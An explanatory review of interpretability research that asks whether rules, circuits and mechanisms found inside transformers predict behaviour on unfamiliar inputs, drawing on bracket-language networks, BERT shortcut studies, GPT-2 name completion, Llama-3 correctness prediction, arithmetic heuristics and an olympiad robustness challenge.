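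This program also suggests that the description might fail on long strings. One extra level of nesting changes the difference between the shares by 1/51, or about 0.02, after 50 characters, but by only about 0.007 after 150. The rule works at any length if the arithmetic is exact, so it does not predict the errors of a network with limited numerical precision, which would eventually confuse neighbouring depths if it could read long enough strings.

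The researchers trained the transformers on strings of up to about 50 characters and tested them on strings of up to 150. They considered a program successful if, on at least 90 per cent of strings, it matched the transformer's prediction at every position that counted in training.

| Tasks | Transformer generalised to longer strings | Programs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 of 8 |
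| Algorithmic | No | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 9 of 14 |
| Formal languages | No | 0 of 3 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that transformers that generalise to longer strings often carry out short programs, while those that don't probably rely on more tangled mechanisms. The recovered programs are strong evidence for the first claim, because each accounts for the transformer's internal operations as well as its output. Failures to recover a program are harder to interpret. The team recovered no program from one bracket transformer that generalised, because they could not simplify its rescaling step, although they did recover programs from similar transformers for other depths.

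The researchers also fitted the programs to strings of up to 150 characters and measured the match over the same range. If a transformer did not generalise, its program therefore had to reproduce the transformer's errors on long strings as well as its correct answers on short ones. A short program might have matched such a transformer up to length 50, but this experiment would not have found it. Meeting the 90 per cent threshold also does not show whether the successful programs would have predicted behaviour on long strings if they had been fitted only to short ones. Fitting programs on lengths up to 50 and scoring them separately on lengths 51 to 150 would test that.

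### Rules for features in a language model

A language model performs too many tasks for one short program to cover, so researchers have tried to describe small parts of it. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues studied GPT-2 small in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025). They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break the output of each attention head into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then wrote rules for when each feature becomes active.

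The simplest rules match one word followed later by another. For example, one feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier. The researchers found that around 100 rules of this kind describe most features well, though less well in later layers. But the test compared cases where a feature was most active with cases where it was inactive, and left out weaker activations. All the text came from the collection used to train the autoencoders, so the scores do not measure fidelity on shifted input.

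Some words draw attention away from the first word in a rule and suppress the feature. For example, one feature normally becomes active at "com" after "://", as in a web address, but "twitter" in the text suppresses it. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the examples that matched a rule also contained such a word. In a further experiment, the researchers added these words to the beginning of passages that matched a rule. The feature became less active, and each additional copy weakened it more.

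The plain rule still predicts that the feature will be active, however many distracting words come first. Adding "unless the text contains *twitter*" would correct some of these predictions, but this exception can't capture an effect that grows with each repetition of the word. Other features depend on how often a word appears, such as one that tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times. A rule for such features has to include counts and the strengths of competing words, which brings it closer to the numerical calculation it was meant to replace. On ordinary text, where distracting words are fairly rare, the shorter rule can score well without counts or strengths.

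## Networks trained on examples that fit more than one rule

A description can also score well because typical inputs don't expose its errors. If two rules agree on every training example and on every test example from the same source, a network that follows one will also match the other, and more tests of the same kind can't show which one it follows. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) points out that any finite training set fits more than one rule. Researchers study this by constructing training examples that fit two known rules, then testing the trained networks on inputs where the rules disagree.

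### Counting and nesting

Suppose a network has to accept or reject strings made from one kind of bracket. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones, reading from left to right. Both rules accept `(())` and reject `(()(`.

The counting rule and the nesting rule give different results for `())(`. The string has two brackets of each kind, so the counting rule accepts it. But if we add 1 for each opening bracket and subtract 1 for each closing one, the running total goes 1, 0, −1, 0. It falls below zero at the third bracket, which has no opening bracket to match, so the nesting rule rejects the string.

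Of the 16 possible strings of four brackets, the counting rule and the nesting rule both accept two, both reject ten, and disagree about four. With 20 brackets, they disagree about 167,960 of the 1,048,576 strings, or 16 per cent. If the training set leaves out all the strings they disagree about, a network can classify every training example correctly by following either rule. The counting rule accepts all the omitted strings and the nesting rule rejects them all, so on these strings the counting rule's fidelity is the share the network accepts, and the nesting rule's fidelity is the share it rejects.

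### One hundred copies of a language model

Ordinary English data can fit more than one rule without anyone having planned it. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small component that gives the answer.

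On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then tested the copies on a diagnostic set where certain shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all of the second sentence's words. This wrongly predicts that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On sentences with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

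Shared errors on the ordinary test would have given little warning that the copies treated grammar differently. All 100 copies were wrong on the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary examples, about a third of each copy's mistakes. Some of these examples were arguably mislabelled and others needed knowledge of the world, so copies could share the mistakes without treating grammar in the same way. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work which found that the copies also form two groups by their weights, with a barrier of higher error between those that relied on the word-overlap shortcut and those that did better.

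### What 270 bracket networks learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers on the bracket task, using 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets. The two rules agreed on every string, accepting half and rejecting half. The networks had one, two or three layers and either two or four attention heads per layer. They also differed in their initial weights, the order of the examples, and the amount of weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero. All of them reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings like those in the training set.

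The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings about which the two rules disagree.

| Best simple description on unfamiliar strings | Strings rejected | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0% | 66 |
| First symbol: accept if the string begins with `(` | about 55% | 18 |
| Nesting, at least approximately | 90% or more | 28 |
| None of these to the same standard | various | 158 |

The counting rule predicted every answer of the 66 networks in the first row. The nesting rule's fidelity to these networks fell from at least 99 per cent to zero, but only because it was the wrong rule. The networks still looked rule-governed on unfamiliar input, whereas in Smolensky's argument bad conditions make a system stop looking rule-governed.

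Li and colleagues plotted the networks according to their outputs, saw groups around the rules, and concluded that following a rule is all or nothing. The counts support this only partly. Some of the 158 remaining networks came close to a rule, including 15 with three layers that rejected fewer than 10 per cent of the strings, but many were not close to either rule. Only three networks rejected every string, as the nesting rule requires. Under a looser test, a network counted as following a rule if its rejection rate settled at or below 20 per cent or at or above 80 per cent during training, and 53 per cent of the networks met this standard. For the rest, neither rule would reliably describe their behaviour on unfamiliar strings.

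Depth made a large difference. Of the 66 exact counters, 61 had one layer, and none of the one-layer networks learned nesting. Two-layer networks leaned towards nesting more than three-layer networks did. The number of attention heads had no significant effect.

### The same ambiguity in English questions

A speaker turns "my unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question by moving "does" to the front. This fits two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different questions for "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The main-clause rule gives the correct question, "does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

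In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers on questions that fit both rules and on statements that the networks only had to copy. The copied statements did not directly show how to form a question, but they largely determined which rule the networks learned. All 50 networks failed to learn the main-clause rule when none of the copied statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, like "who doesn't sing" in the example. When every copied statement had such a clause, the networks strongly favoured the main-clause rule.

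The variety of sentence structures among the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than five structures, networks applied the main-clause rule to structures they had seen but not to new ones. With at least 50, they reliably settled on the rule. With numbers in between, accuracy on unfamiliar sentences kept rising and falling during training, while accuracy on familiar ones stayed steady. When Qin and colleagues mixed statements that favoured different rules, the networks whose behaviour had stabilised followed one rule or the other completely. Some of the bracket networks may have shown intermediate behaviour because their training stopped before they settled on a rule.

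*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) proves a related result for transformers trained by a simplified procedure. A shortcut based on position fits every training example, but the transformers don't learn it if the data are diverse enough. A researcher who knows the training data may therefore have some evidence about which of two rules a network has learned before examining the network.

Li and colleagues trained 79 transformers of the same design on the question task, and all of them handled familiar sentences perfectly. The networks also divided into a group that favoured the first auxiliary and a group that favoured the main one.

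### Shortcuts left over from early training

The 18 bracket networks in the first-symbol group show most clearly that a description based on a network's typical behaviour can fail on unfamiliar input. The first symbol predicted almost all of their answers on unfamiliar strings, but they could not have been judging familiar strings by it alone. Every familiar string that both rules accept begins with `(`, as do about half of those that both reject, so judging by the first symbol would be right only about 75 per cent of the time.

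The fidelity of each description for these 18 networks follows from the reported behaviour:

| Description | Familiar strings | Unfamiliar strings |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | at least 99% | about 45% |
| Nesting | at least 99% | about 55% |
| First symbol | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| Counting and first symbol together | at least 99% | nearly 100% |

Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training, when judging by the first symbol is better than guessing. The network later learns to count, which makes the shortcut unnecessary, but nothing in the training examples penalises keeping it. They suppose that the network suppresses the shortcut on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones.

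The last row of the table suggests a simpler possibility, that the network uses the same procedure in both conditions. It could accept a string only if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets *and* begins with `(`. This would give the right answer to every familiar string, because any familiar string with equal numbers begins with `(` and the second check would never change the answer. On unfamiliar strings the numbers are always equal, so the first bracket would decide the answer.

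The evidence that the check is left over from an earlier stage is indirect but fairly good. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting had earlier gone through a period of rejecting about 55 per cent of the unfamiliar strings. The researchers examined saved copies of the networks and confirmed that one-layer networks with this rejection rate almost always judged by the first symbol. Weight decay tends to remove whatever the task doesn't need, and none of the 60 one-layer networks trained with it ended up judging by the first symbol, compared with 18 of the 30 trained without it. The researchers did not locate the components responsible for the check.

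Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, searched transformers trained on English questions for subsets of attention heads that followed each rule. They did this by removing the other heads without changing the remaining weights. One partly trained network got 30 per cent of the unfamiliar questions right. It got them all right when some heads were removed, but removing a different set made it get every unfamiliar question wrong and every familiar one right, as the first-auxiliary rule predicts.

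The researchers could still find the subset of the network that followed the first-auxiliary rule late in training, when the complete network mostly followed the main-clause rule. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the main-clause rule to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a first-auxiliary subset, even after trying 128 search settings. This is good evidence that training on ambiguous data can leave a network with a second rule that never shows in its typical answers.

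Some shortcuts are more than leftovers, however. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) studied BERT on the same sentence-implication task that McCoy and colleagues used. They found nine attention heads that appeared in every reduced version of the model, including versions that handled unfamiliar sentences no better than a shortcut would. Several of these heads simply attended to words that occurred in both sentences.

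Removing three of the nine heads lowered accuracy on ordinary sentences only from 83.3 to 80.4 per cent, but accuracy on sentences with the subject and object swapped fell from 86.7 to 3.6 per cent. The rest of the model evidently used the heads' simple word-matching information to compute something more sophisticated. Removing these heads to get rid of a shortcut would have made the model rely on shortcuts more.

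### Predicting the rule from familiar strings

Li and colleagues wanted to predict which rule a bracket network would follow on unfamiliar strings by examining it only on familiar ones. They looked at how each attention head distributed its attention at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. A position counts as a violation if the running total there is below zero. A head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violation more attention than any non-violating position, or gives every violation less. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this in at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

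Both rules reject all of those strings, and a network could reject them just by comparing the total numbers of brackets. A head that separates violations from other positions therefore computes something the counting rule doesn't require, which makes it a plausible sign of nesting.

The researchers checked this sign in the 180 networks with two or three layers. Of those with a hierarchical head, 96 per cent rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings, as a network that leans towards nesting would. But of all the networks that rejected more than half, only 68 per cent had one. The others may have used less recognisable attention patterns. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) argues, from theory and experiments on transformers that generate bracket strings, that attention spread evenly over the string can be enough for this task.

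Another test used networks held out from fitting the predictors. It used AUC-ROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well each predictor ranked networks that followed the nesting rule above those that didn't.

| Predictor | New networks with familiar settings | New networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
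| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar networks had already been tested on unfamiliar strings, a network's depth and weight decay predicted its behaviour better than its internals did. Examining the attention helped when the network's settings were new. General statistics, such as the largest attention on any position, predicted behaviour about as well as the pattern chosen for its connection with nesting. The interpretation therefore helped explain the signal but was not needed for prediction.

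For the question task, the sign was a head in the first three layers that gave more than 20 per cent of its attention to the main auxiliary in most familiar sentences. This sign is weaker in principle because the main auxiliary in those sentences is also the first one, so a head that attended to the first auxiliary would qualify too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with an imagined translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A unit that responds to doctors in those data can't be distinguished from one that responds to men.

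The prediction was also weaker in practice. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head. The reported scores imply that about 45 of these favoured the main-clause rule, as did about 8 of the 20 without the head. Predicting from the head would have been right for about 57 networks, compared with about 53 for predicting that every network favoured the main-clause rule.

### When a predictive pattern works against the rule

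Most of the hierarchical heads in the bracket networks were of a type that Li and colleagues call sign-matching. Such a head attends more to violations (brackets where the running total is negative) if the last bracket is a violation, and more to the other brackets if it isn't. In `())())`, the total ends at −2, so the head attends more to the third, fifth and sixth brackets. All the unfamiliar strings end with a total of zero, so the head should attend more to non-violations. In `())(`, these are the first, second and fourth brackets.

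But 25 per cent of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. Describing those heads as sign-matching was therefore accurate only on familiar strings, even when the description of the whole network also held on unfamiliar ones.

The researchers tested whether the attention patterns helped the networks apply the nesting rule by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. They grouped the networks by what their heads had done on unfamiliar strings before this ablation. Networks with heads that had favoured violations on those strings, including heads that had switched, became worse at nesting. Networks with heads that were still sign-matching became better at it. The researchers got similar results when they altered one head at a time or used each head's average attention pattern.

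Sign-matching on unfamiliar strings was associated with the nesting rule but also interfered with it. Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching heads could be side effects of learning to nest, or could malfunction on unfamiliar input. They doubt that the heads are leftovers like the first-symbol check, because weight decay made these heads more common.

This result is less damaging to causal explanation than it may seem. When the researchers grouped the networks by the heads' behaviour on familiar strings, which the prediction was based on, ablating either type of head tended to make nesting worse. The surprising improvement appeared only when they reclassified the heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. In the question task, altering the predictive heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so those heads seemed neither to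 help nor to hinder.

Making attention uniform reduced the bracket networks' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but often considerably changed their answers to unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the two effects across networks was 0.24. Ablation on familiar input was therefore a poor guide to what a network depended on when the input was unfamiliar. Other components may have compensated unevenly, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

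### Prediction without a causal account

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge an interpretation partly by whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs, even if it does not identify what causes that behaviour. They compare their approach to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance without establishing how the two are connected. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) made the same case in an earlier version of the bracket study, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*.

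The bracket results support this as a claim about what is possible. Lee and colleagues judge that the analysis of attention fails all three of their standards for interpretation, including prediction. That looks too pessimistic for these small networks. A correlation can still fail without warning when networks are trained differently, and an accurate causal account would give some idea of when to expect that. In large language models, Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role were the most robust predictors of correct answers.

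A more practical objection is that the method needs many comparable networks. Li and colleagues could learn that a certain head was associated with nesting because they had trained hundreds of transformers and tested them all on the unfamiliar strings. Someone with a single large model cannot make that comparison, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that individual heads may matter less in larger models. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) does not need to specify the competing rules. It scores image-recognition networks by how well the circuit for each class is preserved between different styles of image. The scores ranked 48 networks in nearly the same order as their accuracy on an unfamiliar style, with a correlation of 0.88. But this method still compares networks with one another, and it predicts how often each will be right, not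 which wrong answers it will give.

The bracket method also requires researchers to know the candidate rules. If they knew only the nesting and counting rules, they would probably conclude that a network with no hierarchical head counts. They would then have misclassified all 18 first-symbol networks, which had no hierarchical heads either. Li and colleagues discovered the first-symbol rule by examining the networks' answers to unfamiliar strings, but the method is supposed to make those answers unnecessary.

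## Mechanisms found inside language models as predictors on unfamiliar input

Li and colleagues compared hundreds of small networks. Researchers with a single large language model can instead trace how it answers one familiar kind of prompt, summarise the process as a short algorithm, and use that algorithm to predict what the model will do with other prompts.

### How a model completes a sentence with a name

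GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". To find the components responsible, they run the model on a second version in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". They record one attention head's output in that run and insert it into a run on the original sentence. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops, the head carries information about which name to choose. They repeat this for other heads, then for the earlier components whose output those heads use, until they reach the words of the prompt.

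This takes a separate run for every component, which is expensive in a large model. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a cheaper estimate:

estimated effect = (slope of the output score with respect to the activation) × (change in the activation).

Two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation are enough to estimate the effect of every component. But the formula assumes the effect is proportional to the change in activation, so it can be badly wrong when that change is large.

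*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced the name-completion mechanism in GPT-2 small. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the resulting algorithm in three steps:

1. Find all the names in the text so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

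Different attention heads carry out different parts of this. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and so detect the repetition. Induction heads also detect it, using information about the first "John" that previous-token heads have copied to the following word. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and steer the name-mover heads away from that name. The name-mover heads then attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

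Nothing in the algorithm is specific to shops or drinks, so it should apply to many other sentences. It should fail when both names occur twice, because step 2 would remove both and leave nothing to output.

### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

Nainani and colleagues tested this by mentioning Mary again, for example with "Mary was happy", before John gives the drink. A second version also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary appears three times and John twice. Removing every repeated name leaves no name to answer with in either version. In the second version, removing only the most repeated name gives the wrong answer, "John".

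The researchers ran 200 prompts of each kind through the full model and through the circuit, the part of the model that supposedly carries out the algorithm. The scores below are average logit differences. A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds of the right name over the wrong one.

| Prompt | Algorithm's answer | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only John repeated | Mary | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
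| Both names repeated | none | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times, John twice | none, or John | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

A score of 2.12 corresponds to odds of about 8 to 1, so GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89 per cent of the time when the algorithm gave no answer. Repeating "Mary" did harm, as the algorithm predicted, but did not cause the complete failure it also predicted. The model's odds fell from about 33 to 1 on the original prompts to 8 to 1, and then to 3.4 to 1 when "Mary" occurred three times. This suggests that repetition counts against a name without ruling it out, like one of Smolensky's soft constraints.

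The circuit's scores are harder to explain, because they hardly fell. On prompts designed to make it fail, the circuit seemed to do the task better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced most of this to mean ablation, which replaced every connection outside the circuit with its average value. John was the only repeated name in the original prompts, so only the second "John" has an intact connection to the heads that detect repetition. The circuit therefore can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too, and it always suppresses "John", the wrong answer in every test prompt.

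In the full model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, the same head attends mainly to "John". The circuit's high accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the mechanism generalises, because the test removed the information that should have caused the failure.

When the researchers traced new circuits for the altered prompts, they found stronger evidence that the mechanism carries over. Both new circuits used all the components of the original and added connections from the extra words. The circuit for prompts in which both names occurred twice shared 92 per cent of its connections with the original, and the circuit for prompts in which Mary occurred three times shared 85 per cent. The model evidently used the same parts in the new conditions, even though the three-step summary of what those parts do no longer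 predicted the answer.

*Interpretability in the Wild* had already used the circuit to design similar misleading prompts, and the model did worse on them. This is a real prediction from a mechanism, but a modest one, since the researchers accepted that someone could have found such simple examples with enough effort, without knowing about the circuit.

### Checking whether the mechanism is working

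An algorithm that fails on some unfamiliar prompts would still be useful if people could tell which prompts it applied to. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang and colleagues tried to do this with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used five tasks whose mechanisms earlier researchers had at least partly traced. For each task, they wrote typical prompts, then altered them in ways that lowered the model's accuracy but should not affect the right answer.

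| Task | Accuracy on typical prompts | Altered prompts and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Name the person who is mentioned only once | 98% | Chinese names, 83%; a story followed by a question, 71% |
| Decide whether a price is within a range | 96% | Another currency sign, 91%; typing errors, 80% |
| Name the country a city is in | 90% | Japanese template, 86%; two worked examples from one country, 78% |
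| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 65% | "Alfa, Bravo" in place of A, B, 60%; a misleading fifth option, 55% |
| Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | 97% | Longer passages, 96%; reworded request, 92% |

The misleading fifth option was "The correct answer is A", and the researchers left out questions whose correct answer was A. In the Harry Potter task, the model read a passage and had to say which book it came from. A response counted as correct if it did not reveal the answer.

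Huang and colleagues use "shifted" to mean different from the prompts used to study the mechanism, not different from the model's training data, which are often unavailable. They chose alterations that noticeably reduced accuracy, so the results don't measure how often ordinary changes of wording do so.

Two proposed methods estimate whether a language model's answer is right. Both first use interchange interventions, which swap internal values between runs, to find where the model stores an intermediate result of the algorithm. Counterfactual simulation copies the stored result from a new prompt into runs on prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the new prompt gets a high score. Value probing trains a simple classifier to recognise the possible stored results and uses the classifier's confidence in the one it finds as the score,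 so an ambiguous value gets a low score.

### The price-range task step by step

A typical prompt in this task is "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $12." The algorithm makes two checks and answers yes only if the price passes both:

- Is the price above the lower limit? 12 is more than 5, so it passes.
- Is the price below the upper limit? 12 is not less than 10, so it fails.

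In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the results of the checks are available in layers 8 to 12, at the whole-number part of the item's price.

Researchers can test whether the upper-limit check works on a prompt with a currency sign that they did not use when they traced the mechanism. They start with another prompt that the model answers correctly, such as "between $3 and $9? Item: $6", where the price passes both checks and the answer is yes. They then replace the stored result of its upper-limit check with the result from the prompt with the new currency sign, whose price should fail that check. Under the algorithm, the answer should change to no.

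They repeat this with other correctly answered prompts. If the answer changes to no in 18 of 20 cases, the score is 0.9. If the unfamiliar sign has disturbed the comparison, the stored result may be unclear and change only 9 of the 20 answers, for a score of 0.45. With this lower score, the method treats the model's answer to the new prompt as more likely to be wrong.

The lower-limit check needs different prompts, such as "between $8 and $15? Item: $4". The answer is no only because $4 is below the lower limit, so copying in a pass from the new prompt should change it to yes. Value probing would instead apply its classifier to the stored result for the new prompt. If the classifier were 98 per cent confident that this result was a fail, the model's answer would probably be right. A confidence of 55 per cent would be a warning that the answer might be wrong.

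Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two older kinds. A confidence score uses the probability that the model assigns to its own output. A correctness probe is a classifier trained on the model's activations to separate right answers from wrong ones, without using information about how the model does the task. They tested each method on equal numbers of right and wrong answers and measured AUC-ROC, the probability that the method ranks a right answer above a wrong one.

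On typical price prompts, a correctness probe applied to the end of the prompt scored 0.96, better than counterfactual simulation at 0.91 and value probing at 0.89. With the new currency symbol, the probe fell to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.86 and value probing 0.78. The probe had apparently learned signs of error specific to the original prompts.

### Results across the five tasks

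On shifted prompts, counterfactual simulation improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over the earlier methods and was the best method in eight of the ten shifted conditions. The size of its advantage varied, as seven of those conditions show. The "best earlier method" is whichever confidence score or correctness probe performed best in each condition, excluding probes of the locations where the mechanism stores its results.

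| Shifted condition | Best earlier method | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| New currency sign | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Country task, Japanese template | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Country task, examples from one country | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Misleading fifth option | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
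| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The gain was largest for names and prices, where the algorithm covers the whole task. It was small for the exam questions, which come from 57 subjects. For these, the researchers had a mechanism for choosing among the options but not for working out the answer to a question about law or algebra. Value probing beat the best earlier method in only four of the ten conditions, so knowing where a model stores a result doesn't guarantee a better prediction.

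In another experiment with the country task, the researchers varied which country the worked examples came from. The model was 89 per cent accurate with examples from Vietnam and 72 per cent accurate with examples from Suriname. The best confidence score fell from 0.93 with Vietnam to 0.74 with Suriname, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.93 with both. Counterfactual simulation therefore had an advantage only with the Suriname examples, where the model was less accurate and a warning is more useful.

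These results concern whether the model's answer is right, and a low score does not identify which wrong answer it will give. The price task has only two possible answers, so knowing that the model is wrong is enough to work out its answer. In the country task, a low score leaves more than a hundred possible wrong answers, so the method can't be credited with predicting which errors the model makes.

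Counterfactual simulation checks one prompt at a time, after the model has processed it, because it needs the stored result from that prompt. It therefore can't be used to predict from the algorithm alone that Chinese names will cause more mistakes than a Japanese template. It still partly answers Smolensky's demand for a theory of where a symbolic description is valid. A high score is evidence that the model is still computing the intermediate result as described, while a low score is a sign that the description may not apply.

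The predictions generally improved as interchange interventions succeeded more often, but this trend did not hold once nearly all of them succeeded. Some stored results in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these results easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. In the price task, for example, a model might read the price correctly but compare it wrongly, so checking only that it had read the price would miss the mistake.

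In ordinary use, wrong answers are much rarer than in a balanced test. Suppose a threshold flags 80 per cent of the wrong answers to prompts with the new currency sign and 20 per cent of the right ones. The model is 91 per cent accurate on these prompts, so in 1,000 answers the method would flag 72 of the 90 errors and 182 of the 910 correct answers. Only about 28 per cent of the flagged answers would be wrong. That might be enough to choose which answers a person should review, but not to reject answers automatically.

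The method also takes a lot of compute, because every check requires many extra runs of the model. For this reason, Huang and colleagues did not try it on a model with 70 billion weights. The method also depends on recognising an answer in the model's output. A simpler version that compared the first words of the outputs, without picking out "yes" or "no", scored only 0.62 with the new currency sign.

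### Arithmetic as many partial shortcuts

Counterfactual simulation requires an algorithm with intermediate results to look for, and a model may do a task without one. The school method for adding two numbers, for example, produces an intermediate result, the digit carried to the next column. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the mechanism behind simple arithmetic in several language models. They found no such procedure, but a fairly small set of units that each respond to some pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it.

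For 226 − 68, one unit might favour answers between 150 and 180 and another might favour answers ending in 8. Both would favour 158, 168 and 178, so further units would have to raise 158 above the other two. No single unit computes the subtraction. The researchers sorted the units by the kind of pattern they respond to, such as numbers within a certain range, and found that together the units accounted for most of the models' accuracy. In a model whose training they could follow, this combination was the main source of correct answers from early on.

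The rule "subtract the second number from the first" can predict a model's answers almost perfectly on easy problems without describing any of the model's steps. It can't predict errors, which should occur where the model's shortcuts give too little support to the right answer. As with the closing parentheses that Rai and colleagues studied, a description that predicted the errors would have to include how strongly each mechanism supports the right answer or a wrong one.

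Language models may also do arithmetic in other ways. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that answered immediately. A model that writes out the columns and carries digits in its text can use a procedure that these units lack.

### An account that predicted an error

Researchers can sometimes use a mechanism to predict a particular kind of mistake. Many documents break lines at roughly the same width, so a model continuing one has to predict when the next word will not fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2026) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line and estimates the line width from earlier lines. It represents each quantity as a position along a curve in its activation space. Attention heads compare the two positions to estimate how many characters remain, and the model then accounts for the length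 of the next word.

To track the length of a line, some attention heads attend to the previous line break. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that these heads could also attend to "@@", which separates sections in files that record code changes. When they inserted "@@" into ordinary text, it drew attention away from the real line break, and the model became worse at predicting where the line should end. Most other character pairs had little effect, but some that are common in code also disrupted the count. The researchers compare the effect to a visual illusion.

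Under the rule "start a new line when the next word does not fit", "@@" counts as two more characters, so the rule predicts nothing unusual. A description that includes what the heads attend to predicts that the model will err by misjudging the length of the line, which is more specific than a warning that some answer may be wrong. But this prediction came from close inspection of the heads in one older model, and no one would have reached it from the short rule alone.

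### A competition to detect fragile reasoning

Researchers often choose mechanisms to study because they are easy to trace, so success with them may not carry over to harder tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition based on olympiad mathematics. Each team's program receives a problem, a model that has solved it, and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still solve the problem after changes of that type. The model counts as fragile on that problem if it gets most of the altered versions wrong.

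The organisers write each problem as a template with a program that calculates its answer. In a geometry problem, for example, the lengths of a triangle's sides become variables, and the program works out the answer for any suitable lengths. This gives them new versions with known answers. Other changes rename the variables, reword the problem, add irrelevant information or introduce typing errors. Some of the examples they report are large:

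| Change | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 60% |
| Typing errors | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 30% |
| Renamed variables | Qwen3.5 | 60% | 20% |

Each row covers one problem chosen to illustrate the effect, so the figures are not typical failure rates. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The plan for the AIMO Interpretability Challenge was to have 150 problems for developing methods, 30 private problems for the final test, and at least eight models, giving about 240 test cases. At least half of the problems in each set were to be unpublished, which makes it less likely that a model has memorised them. According to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website, a "robust" model is the highest-ranked one that passes all the checks, and a "spurious" model is the highest-ranked one shown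 to rely on at least one misleading pattern. A separate track uses models with fewer than ten billion weights, for methods that need a lot of computing.

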